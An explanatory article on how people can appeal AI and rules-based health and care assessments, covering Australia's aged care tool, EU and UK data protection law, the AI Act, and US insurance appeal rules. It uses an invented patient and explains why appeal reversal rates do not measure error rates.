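# Human appeals against AI health assessments: how they work and what keeps them from becoming rubber stamps

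## What is a contested AI health assessment?

An AI health assessment is a software output about a person's health, care needs or entitlement to care that affects what happens to that person. The software may be a model trained on data, or it may apply fixed rules. The assessment becomes contested when the person, or someone acting for them, believes it is wrong and wants it changed. The usual way to get it changed is an appeal, a request that someone reconsider a decision and change it if it is wrong.

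Running the software again seldom helps, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs. The person needs a human reviewer who can correct the inputs or set the result aside. Some reviewers can do neither in practice. A rubber stamp here means a human review that has almost no chance of changing a wrong result.

### Where these assessments occur

Health insurers use such software mainly in utilization review, the process by which an insurer decides whether to pay for care that a doctor recommends. It includes prior authorization, an approval that must be obtained before treatment for the insurer to pay, and concurrent review, a review of whether care already under way should continue. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization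 and 44% for adjudicating claims. Several of the lawsuits gathered in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) involve programs that predict how long elderly patients will take to recover. The plaintiffs allege that insurers refuse to pay for care beyond the predicted time, even when doctors have written that the patients need it.

In publicly funded care, the question is how much help the state will pay for. The policy scholar Laura Davy describes the Australian process in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. An assessor interviews an older person at home and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which scores them and assigns the person to one of eight funding levels. Based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, being placed one level too low can cost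 a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

Hospitals and clinics use software to rank patients by urgency, read scans, and suggest diagnoses or treatments. The results usually go to a clinician, not to the patient. IBM's Oncology Expert Advisor, one of the systems on Mansi and Riedl's list, was built to give doctors treatment recommendations for individual cancer patients. A patient may wait longer or get one drug instead of another without ever receiving anything that looks like a decision, and may not learn that software played a part.

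Apps and chatbots are the least formal setting. Suppose a mood-tracking app infers from a user's late-night messages that he is at risk of harming himself. It stops the conversation, shows him a crisis line and alerts a contact he had named earlier. The inference may be wrong and has already had consequences, but nobody issued a decision or sent him a letter explaining where to dispute it.

### An invented patient

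Mrs Dunn and the details of her case are invented, but the outline follows what plaintiffs allege against American insurers. She is 82 and is in a rehabilitation facility after a hip operation. When she arrived, her insurer's software predicted that she would recover in 14 days. Her notes record a fall on day 12, and on day 14 the insurer ends her cover. Her claim depends on medical necessity, the test of whether this patient needs this treatment.

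### Deciding, advising, and the kind of software

An AI output is a decision if it takes effect unless someone with authority replaces it, and advice if a person still has to decide and may depart from it. Software can shift from one to the other with little change on the screen.

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool went from supporting a human decision to making it. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the tool's trial data, in a review included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). It judged the data mainly for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without setting funding directly. Its brief did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. When the new home-care programme began in November 2025, the department told assessors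 not to use the override function to move anyone from one ongoing home-support level to another. Under the department's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), such a change is unlawful, although the software still lets an assessor make it.

American insurers present the opposite problem, because the software officially only advises, but its advice may in practice determine the decision. Many plans must by law have a medical professional review every denial, but Mello and colleagues describe growing concern that these reviews are superficial. The software may assemble the evidence and write the summary the reviewer reads, which can suggest an answer before the reviewer opens the file, and insurers may press reviewers to follow the recommendation. Mello and colleagues also write that there is little concrete evidence about how extensively insurers use these tools or how well the tools work,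 so the mechanism is plausible but its effect has not yet been measured.

How the software arrives at its output is a separate matter. With fixed rules, people write down the conditions and the program applies them. A learned model extracts statistical patterns from past cases, and nobody writes the conditions at all. The Australian tool belongs with the fixed rules: the department says that it is not AI, and the Australian National Audit Office, in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, also calls it rules-based. (The boundary is a little blurry, since the department built the rules on data from more than 22,000 assessments.)

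Errors are easier to find in a published rule than in a predictive model, because an expert can read the rule line by line and locate the step that went wrong. Mello and colleagues point out that a predictive model shows little about what drove a particular denial, which makes the denial hard to challenge as unreasonable. If the insurer trained the model on its own past denials, the model may also repeat their errors.

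Whether a tool counts as AI matters less to the person affected than whether anyone can change the result. Davy calls the question of whether the Australian tool is AI "beside the point". She asks whether people can see how a system works, whether the professionals who use it can exercise judgement, and whether anyone is accountable for its decisions. If one patient faces a fully published rule that no official may depart from, and another faces an opaque prediction that her doctor is free to ignore and does ignore, the first patient understands her result far better but cannot get it changed.

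### What people dispute

The simplest complaint is that the data are wrong. For example, an assessor may have recorded that a man can bathe alone when he cannot, or the software may never have received the note about Mrs Dunn's fall. A single appeal can fix this even if the reviewer cannot change the rule, because the same software reassesses the case with the corrected facts and may produce a different result.

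An assessment can reach the wrong conclusion from correct data. Suppose the insurer's software had taken account of the fall and still returned 14 days. Its prediction describes how patients like Mrs Dunn tend to do, so it can be accurate on average and still be wrong for her. An appeal can correct this error only if the reviewer is allowed to weigh the evidence and replace the software's conclusion. This complaint hardly arises when the software applies a fixed rule. If the inputs are true and the program applied the rule correctly, the result is correct under that rule, and the person's real objection is to the rule itself.

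One kind of dispute arises when a rule works tolerably for most people but doesn't fit one person's case. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from an Australian family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months for home care, despite her considerable needs. The article notes that one complaint doesn't show how often this happens. An appeal can help such a person if the reviewer has the power to make exceptions. Otherwise, relief has to come from a change that covers a whole group. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that in June 2026 the Australian government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to register the urgency of fast-deteriorating cases.

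The rule itself may also be wrong. If 14 days is too short for most patients of Mrs Dunn's age and condition, she may win her appeal, but next month's patient will still get 14 days because the appeal changes only her case. To change the rule, a court, a regulator or a legislature has to act, or the organisation has to change it voluntarily. Mansi and Riedl examined 31 American lawsuits and reported harms, including several suits against state governments whose software had cut people's health benefits. In cases of this kind, judges ordered states to stop using the system and return to the earlier method. Many of the lawsuits were class actions, which Mansi and Riedl interpret as a sign that errors were repeated across many people and that it is hard to get redress alone. Their cases come from litigation trackers and an incident database, so they show where disputes surface but not how common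 the errors are.

Individual appeals can still expose a bad rule if someone counts them and looks for patterns. In an investigation covered by Socialmag, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticized the health department for making too little use of complaints to detect malfunctions.

A claimant often cannot tell which of these complaints applies to her. Mrs Dunn does not know whether the software received any record of her fall, so she cannot say whether the data or the conclusion was wrong. She may not even know that software was involved. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell healthcare providers when they have used AI, and that only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients.

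### Appeals and the things people mistake for them

Several other procedures put a human being in front of the same case, and organisations and patients alike can confuse them with an appeal.

| Procedure | When it happens | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-decision check | Before the organisation issues the decision | The proposed result |
| Appeal | After the decision, at the request of the person affected or someone acting for them | The decision |
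| Correction of records | Before or after the decision | The data; the decision stands until somebody reopens it |
| Medical second opinion | Before or after the decision | The evidence; the insurer or agency still decides |

If a doctor at the insurer looked over Mrs Dunn's file before the denial went out, that was a pre-decision check. The insurer can then truthfully say that a human reviewed her case, but she has not yet had an appeal or any chance to put her side. Correcting her record to include the fall, or getting a firm letter from a second specialist, can support her appeal, but neither would restore her cover on its own.

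The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing distinguishes corrections from reassessments in Australian aged care. The official who approved an assessment has 42 days to request a correction, and only for administrative or typographical errors, such as leaving out an approval the official clearly meant to give. If the official changes their mind because of new information, the older person needs a reassessment.

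A reassessment is a new assessment of the person's present needs. If a reviewer sees during an appeal that the person's circumstances have changed significantly, the reviewer may raise the option of withdrawing the appeal and having a reassessment instead. The person can refuse. The result of a reassessment isn't backdated to the original assessment, so someone who accepts may get the right level of care from then on but lose the claim to the care they should have had in the meantime. Mrs Dunn fell two days before the insurer's decision, so her fall is evidence that the decision was wrong when the insurer made it, which is a matter for an appeal.

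### The ladder of review

Appeals usually go through three stages. The first is internal review, in which the organisation reconsiders its own decision. The second is external review by an independent body, such as a review contractor or a tribunal. After that, the appeal can usually go to a court. Some systems skip or combine stages. Some reviewers decide the case anew and give the earlier decision no weight (called "de novo" review), while others ask only whether the earlier decision was lawful or reasonable.

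In Australian aged care, a person has 28 days to request an internal review in writing, and the request must give reasons. The reviewer is a departmental official who took no part in the original decision and ranks at least as high as the person who made it. The reviewer may affirm, vary or replace the decision. If the reviewer does not answer within 90 days, the original decision stands. After that, the person can apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which charges a fee.

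At the first of these levels of appeal, a new official reviews the case under the same legal limits as the original official. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells these internal reviewers to consider whether any of the inputs to the tool were wrong. They can therefore correct errors in the data, but they cannot depart from the rule for someone whose data are accurate and whose case the rule does not fit. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

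Ombudsmen are separate from the appeal process. They investigate how an agency made its decisions and recommend improvements, but they do not decide individual cases again. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. It recommended changing the law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate, but the department only "noted" the recommendation. EconoTimes reports that the investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. An older person who complained to the Ombudsman about her funding level could therefore still be on the same level after the investigation.

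## When does the law give a person a human review?

Australia's aged care law gives people a reviewer who may correct the inputs but may not depart from the rule. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the general right to a human reviewer comes from data protection law and applies when a machine made the decision alone. American health insurance law lets patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, whether a doctor, a fixed rule or a learned model made the decision. Several states have added limits on AI to those older appeal rights.

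A doctor's quick signature on Mrs Dunn's denial therefore does not affect her right to appeal in the United States, but in London or Paris it could determine whether data protection law gives her a human review.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, and only if they have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a similarly significant effect.

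European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. One that relies on a law must follow the safeguards in that law, so whether someone disputing a public care assessment can get a human review depends on the national statute. A solely automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

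Article 22 specifies little about what the human must do. The intervention comes from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so the right amounts to an internal review. The article does not require the reviewer to have medical training. A person who is still dissatisfied can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but either would examine whether the organisation obeyed data protection law. Whether a patient needs three more weeks of rehabilitation falls under national health or insurance law, which may have its own appeals.

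Two rulings of the Court of Justice have made Article 22 harder to avoid. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The lenders made the final decisions, but the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Suppose a software company sells recovery predictions to health insurers, whose staff nearly always end cover on the predicted day. By the same reasoning, the prediction could be the decision, and the company would then have to give the patient the Article 22 safeguards. Applying the ruling to health insurance is an inference from a credit case, and it would depend on evidence of how closely the staff follow the prediction.

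The second ruling, in February 2025, involved the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria and concerned the separate right to information about the logic of an automated decision. According to Rijo, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court rather than refuse to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. A patient could use this right to find out whether the software's data included her fall, but she would need another right to get the result changed.

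Enforcement can be severe, but it is slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros over automated suspensions of drivers from 2020 to 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the EDPB (the board of European data protection authorities), lists Article 22 as one of the two legal grounds. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber considers the fine disproportionate and will appeal. The case did not involve health, but a penalty that arrives four years later would do little for a patient who needs a decision this week.

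### The AI Act: oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it) and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to give this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article lets an affected person ask for her case to be reconsidered.

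Article 86 gives her a right of her own, but only to an explanation. She can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation may help her write an appeal, but Article 86 doesn't give her a right to appeal or to have someone review the decision.

The right is also limited to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and healthcare, software for risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and software for emergency triage. Refusing a claim under an existing private policy does not obviously fall under "risk assessment and pricing". AI that the Act treats as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device is classified under Article 6(1), which Article 86 does not mention. A patient whose scan such a device misread therefore has no right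 to an explanation under Article 86, unless the device is also listed in Annex III.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The original Act set August 2026 as the start for Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement does not clearly apply to it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. A claimant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

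### The United Kingdom: looser rules, except for health data

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it provides safeguards. The regulator, quoted on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

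For AI health assessments, that description is misleading. Under the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR, stricter conditions apply to any significant decision that rests even partly on health data. The organisation may leave such a decision to a machine only if one of these holds:

- the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision;
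- the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it, and in either case there is also a substantial public interest.

Software that assesses someone's health or care needs will nearly always use health data. The old ban, with its exceptions, therefore still applies to these decisions, although the reform loosened it for most others.

Article 22C applies when a decision significantly affects a person and no human was meaningfully involved in making it. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says significant effects may include access to medical interventions and the denial of insurance or benefits.

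Much then depends on what makes human involvement meaningful. The statute says little, apart from a duty to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator proposes that the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
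- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects a human to be involved in the decision about each person. Spot checks are not enough because some decisions go out unchecked. Designing the system does not count as involvement, since the designer never sees the individual case. Entering data for the software to evaluate does not count either. By this standard, an Australian aged care assessor who enters the answers but cannot change the funding level would not make the decision a human one.

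It can be unclear whether a tool that applies fixed rules makes a decision. The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. It does count a system that uses profiling to evaluate a person's entitlement to a benefit. A care tool that uses a published formula to convert interview answers into a funding level falls between these examples. An organisation could argue that people made the decision when they wrote the formula, which would leave the person assessed without Article 22C rights. The better argument seems to be that the tool makes the decision, because it evaluates personal information, but neither example settles the question.

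The ICO calls a pre-decision check "human involvement" and an appeal to a person "human intervention". For human intervention, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets similar standards for the reviewer's authority and training. The organisation should also give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts the system used, and the reviewer should consider any new evidence from the person. The organisation has one month to act on a request, with up to two more months for complex cases. Mrs Dunn's insurer could therefore respond long after her stay had ended and still meet the deadline.

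The reviewer still works for the organisation that made the decision, because Article 22C provides for intervention "on the part of the controller". The kinds of case that count as having meaningful human involvement may also change, because Article 22D lets a minister include or exclude them by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

The ICO's criteria are still a draft, published on 31 March 2026 for a consultation that closed on 29 May. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, still put the text at the drafting stage, with a final version due in winter 2026. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November, still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The older guidance remains available until the new version replaces it. A statutory code that courts must take into account in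 relevant cases will follow, but it is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### The United States: appeals against any denial

Appeal rights in the United States depend on who provides the health insurance. The most protective rules apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans get their public Medicare benefits.

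Legal requirements for human review begin before a denial. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research department, summarises a federal rule that took effect in January 2024. Plans may use algorithms, but they must base medical-necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual", and a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the determination. In answers to insurers' questions in February 2024, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied the rule to a case much like Mrs Dunn's. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but it cannot end cover on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. CMS later proposed a further rule on automated systems, aimed at equitable treatment,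 but left it out of the final regulations of April 2025.

If the plan denies care anyway, the patient can ask it for a reconsideration. Under section 422.590 of the Medicare regulations, the reviewer must be someone who took no part in the first decision. If the denial was based on a lack of medical necessity, the reviewer must also be a physician with expertise appropriate to the treatment, though not necessarily in the same specialty as the patient's own doctor.

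Unusually, if the plan upholds any part of its denial, it must send the file to an independent review contractor, even if the patient doesn't ask. It must also forward the case if it misses its deadline. Automatic forwarding protects people who are too ill or tired to appeal twice. In Australian aged care, by contrast, the older person has to take the next step herself.

Forwarding cannot protect people who never appeal, because it starts only after a request for reconsideration. The reconsideration rules predate the present software and do not mention it, so they give the physician no express right to see the tool's inputs. A patient like Mrs Dunn has a quicker route. When a Medicare Advantage plan ends cover in a skilled nursing facility, the patient can take the dispute to an independent reviewer without first asking the insurer to reconsider.

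Most private employers' health plans come under different rules, in section 2560.503-1 of the Labor Department's regulations. The person who decides an appeal must give no deference to the original denial, and cannot be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. If the denial was based on medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training, who cannot be the one the plan consulted for the original denial or that professional's subordinate. The reviewer must also consider everything the patient submits, including new evidence.

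This is a fresh review, which suits AI health assessments well. If the software's prediction led to the first denial, the reviewer does not have to defer to that denial. Review in court is often weaker. Many plan documents give the administrator discretion to interpret the plan, and since a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, judges in such cases have generally asked only whether the decision was reasonable. The patient's best chance of having someone decide the medical question anew may therefore come before the case reaches a judge.

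The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added a right to external review for most private health plans, whether people buy them directly or get them through work. The right covers denials that involve medical judgement, including those based on medical necessity, and patients can usually use it once their internal appeal has failed. Under the federal process, an independent review organisation decides the case anew, and the insurer must comply. Some states run their own versions. The patient has to request the review, normally within four months. Disputes solely about the policy's wording do not qualify, and neither do most disputes under plans that are still exempt because they existed before the Act.

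### State laws on AI denials

The federal appeal rules are the same whether or not software produced the denial. California and four other states have passed laws that specifically address the use of software in denials. The main points of KLRD's summary of those laws are as follows.

| Law | Human role before a denial | Conditions on the software |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make the final decision on medical necessity | It must use the patient's own history and circumstances; state agencies may inspect it |
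| Arizona HB 2175 | A health care provider must independently review the case | The insurer may not rely solely on any other source |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not itself deny care | It must take account of medical history and individual circumstances; the state may audit it |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI output may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care | The insurer must disclose its use to patients and providers |
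| Texas SB 815 | AI may not make an adverse decision on medical necessity | Insurers may use it only for administrative support or fraud detection |

All five laws regulate the pre-decision check, so a patient who believes that the check failed still has to use the ordinary appeal. The laws also do not cover many patients, because federal law largely shields Medicare Advantage plans and employers that pay their workers' claims from their own funds from state insurance rules. If Mrs Dunn has a Medicare Advantage plan, California's physician requirement does not help her, and she depends on the federal one.

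A ban on denials by software may also fail to cover how insurers use the software. KLRD cites a 2025 survey of 93 insurers by the state insurance commissioners' association. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68% used or were exploring AI for approving prior authorizations and only 12% for denying them. If a program approves the easy requests and sends the rest to a doctor, it has denied nobody, but the doctor knows that the program did not approve any of the requests it sent. Texas permits "administrative support", and whether that includes sorting or summarising files could matter more to patients than the ban itself.

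California also has rules on automated decisions by businesses in general. Its privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in certain fields, including healthcare. A business must usually let people opt out unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The privacy statute behind the rules exempts much of the medical information that hospitals and insurers hold under other confidentiality laws, so the rules may apply to a wellness app outside those laws even when they don't apply to a hospital.

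Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further, providing for an appeal against adverse AI-assisted decisions in healthcare and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, and continued to argue over its content, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what a Colorado resident can claim now. The state's separate insurance regulations, which KLRD describes, cover how insurers govern their models and do not provide patients with a human reviewer.

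### When a signature is enough

Several of these laws share a weak point. Article 22 and its British successor apply to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Nebraska forbids AI output as the "sole basis" of a denial, and Arizona and California use similar tests. An organisation can therefore try to avoid these laws by having a person approve what the software proposes, so that on paper the software did not decide alone.

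Some evidence suggests that organisations describe their systems in ways that have this effect. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead, and takes this as a sign that many systems keep some human involvement, which may be true. In another survey it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but both figures are self-reported.

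Inside Privacy reports that the regulator engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that many called their tools decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. A company's label is therefore poor evidence of who decides. The employers took part voluntarily and none of this concerned healthcare, so the finding cannot show how often health insurers mislabel their tools in this way.

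European regulators address the loophole by requiring more than a human signature. The data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be "not a token review", and Rijo explains that Article 22 still applies when a reviewer approves every score. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the ICO advised organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the software.

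The 2026 draft criteria build on the same idea by requiring the reviewer to take the relevant data into account. If Mrs Dunn's insurer were British and its doctor approved her denial after reading only the software's summary, not the nursing notes, the review would probably fail that requirement, even if the doctor had full authority to refuse. The decision would then count as solely automated, and she could demand human intervention under Article 22C. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a prediction can also count as an automated decision if the insurer draws strongly on it, even when a human at the insurer makes the final decision.

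California's new privacy rules contain a comparable test, under which human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The state insurance laws, as KLRD summarises them, rely mostly on professional qualifications and on words such as "independently". A qualified doctor can still sign without reading, and a patient who suspects this needs evidence of what the doctor opened and for how long. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part, which would provide some of that evidence if the patient could obtain it.

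Even a strict test leaves a gap when organisations act in good faith, because a genuine human review before a decision removes the legal duty to provide one afterwards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local councils, points out that human review plays two roles in British law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard that organisations owe people when the decision is solely automated. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* presents employers with a choice between review before the decision and review afterwards.

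A British patient whose insurer's doctor read the whole file carefully and still got it wrong has no right under Article 22C to a second human opinion. She would need to use the insurer's complaints procedure or another appeal outside data protection law. An American patient in the same position would have a right to appeal, and in an employer plan the new reviewer could not defer to the first doctor's decision.

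## What do appeal and reversal rates show?

Under American law, most insured patients can appeal a denial, but few do. In Medicare Advantage, those who appeal usually win. Insurers in several American programmes must report appeal outcomes, whether or not software was used in the decision.

### The newest figures

In 2024, the latest year with figures for denials, appeals and reversals together, Medicare Advantage plans decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Both the denials and the reversals include partial ones, so approving 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions counts as a denial. The figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*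 (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF of data that insurers reported to CMS.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 figures for insurers with at least 2.5% of their market. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These figures don't show that insurers became stricter or that appeals became less successful, because KFF weighted the percentages by enrolment. That gives more influence to UnitedHealth, a very large insurer that receives few requests per member and denies a high share of them. The reversal figure may also combine internal and external appeals, since CMS asks insurers to count all levels together. Insurers did not have to publish how many denials patients appealed.

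KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy for themselves through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, in the states that use HealthCare.gov. It deals with claims for care that patients have already received. Insurers denied 19% of in-network claims, about 85 million in all, and patients appealed roughly 3 in every 1,000 of those denials. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its published counts give 63%. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate or late claim. Many of these disputes therefore have little in common with Mrs Dunn's.

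| Decisions | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2025, largest insurers, standard requests | 12% | Reporting not required | 67% |
| Marketplace in-network claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | About a third |
| Marketplace prior authorization, 2025, largest insurers, standard requests | 18% | Reporting not required | 43% |

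Denial rates are also a poor way to compare insurers, because they depend on how often doctors have to request approval. In 2024 Elevance received 3.0 requests per Medicare Advantage member and denied 4.2% of them, while UnitedHealth received 1.0 and denied 12.8%. Both insurers therefore denied about 13 requests for every 100 members.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 80.7% covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Doctors who have strong records and staff to send them are more likely to appeal, so the appealed denials may include more errors than the rest. Plaintiffs who allege a 90% error rate for nH Predict, a program that predicts recovery times, also rely on reversals, so their figure may overstate the error rate across all denials for the same reason.

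At the 2024 rates, patients or doctors would appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials and leave 885 unappealed. Insurers would reverse 93 of the 115 and uphold 22.

If every reversal corrected an error and every upheld denial was right, the appeal figures are compatible with any error rate from 9.3% to 97.8%. The low end (93 of the 1,000 denials) assumes that all 885 unappealed denials were right, and the high end (978) assumes that they were all wrong.

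The gap between those bounds, 88.5 percentage points, is the share of denials that nobody appealed. A different reversal rate would move both bounds by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. The bounds also assume that every appeal was decided correctly. If some reversals did not correct an error, the true rate could be below 9.3%, and if some upheld denials were wrong, it could be above 97.8%.

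### What a random re-review adds

To narrow the range, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Investigators drew a random sample of prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 remained after they removed ineligible cases. Coding experts compared each denial with Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the medical records when coverage depended on medical necessity.

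They estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. Within three months, insurers had reversed some of these wrong denials, equal to only 2.8% of all denials. Out of 1,000 denials, about 133 were wrong by Medicare's rules, and about 105 of those still stood three months later. In the sample, insurers had reversed every wrong denial that somebody appealed, but most patients with a wrong denial had not appealed.

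One of the wrong denials involved a situation similar to Mrs Dunn's. A patient recovering from surgery on a broken femur asked for a place in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, and the insurer said a nursing facility or home care would be enough. The physicians disagreed because the patient was also recovering from pneumonia and needed a doctor's supervision.

The method probably favored the insurers. The investigators counted a denial as right if the first physician found the service unnecessary, but as wrong only if three physicians agreed that it was necessary. The insurers also supplied the records, and the investigators could not verify that they were complete.

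The investigators counted a denial as wrong if traditional Medicare would probably have covered the service. Many of the insurers had applied stricter criteria of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and CMS guidance at the time did not make clear when they could do that. A rule that took effect for 2024 bars plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so the 2019 estimate may not describe denials today. But it shows that a programme can have a reversal rate around 80% even when most of its denials follow the coverage rules.

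### What a reversal can mean

The 2019 figures also weakly suggest that insurers reverse some denials that were right when issued. KFF's counts for that year imply that insurers reversed at least 60 of every 1,000 denials, while the inspector general estimated that 28 of every 1,000 were both wrong and reversed within three months. Chance could explain much of this gap, since the estimate's confidence interval runs up to 57, and some reversals may have come after the three months.

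New documents are one innocent explanation for a reversal. If a doctor leaves out a test result and sends it only with the appeal, the insurer's first refusal was reasonable given the file it had. But insurers can also be wrong to ask for more documents. In one case from the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused a scan for a woman with cancer of the womb lining, then approved it five weeks later after her doctor appealed with additional information. The reviewing physicians found that the original request had already contained enough. In another case, the insurer asked for records it already had of a patient's earlier Botox treatment.

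A patient's condition can also change after a denial. If Mrs Dunn had fallen on day 16 instead of day 12, her insurer might have restored her cover because she had since become less steady. The published counts would include that reversal with all the others.

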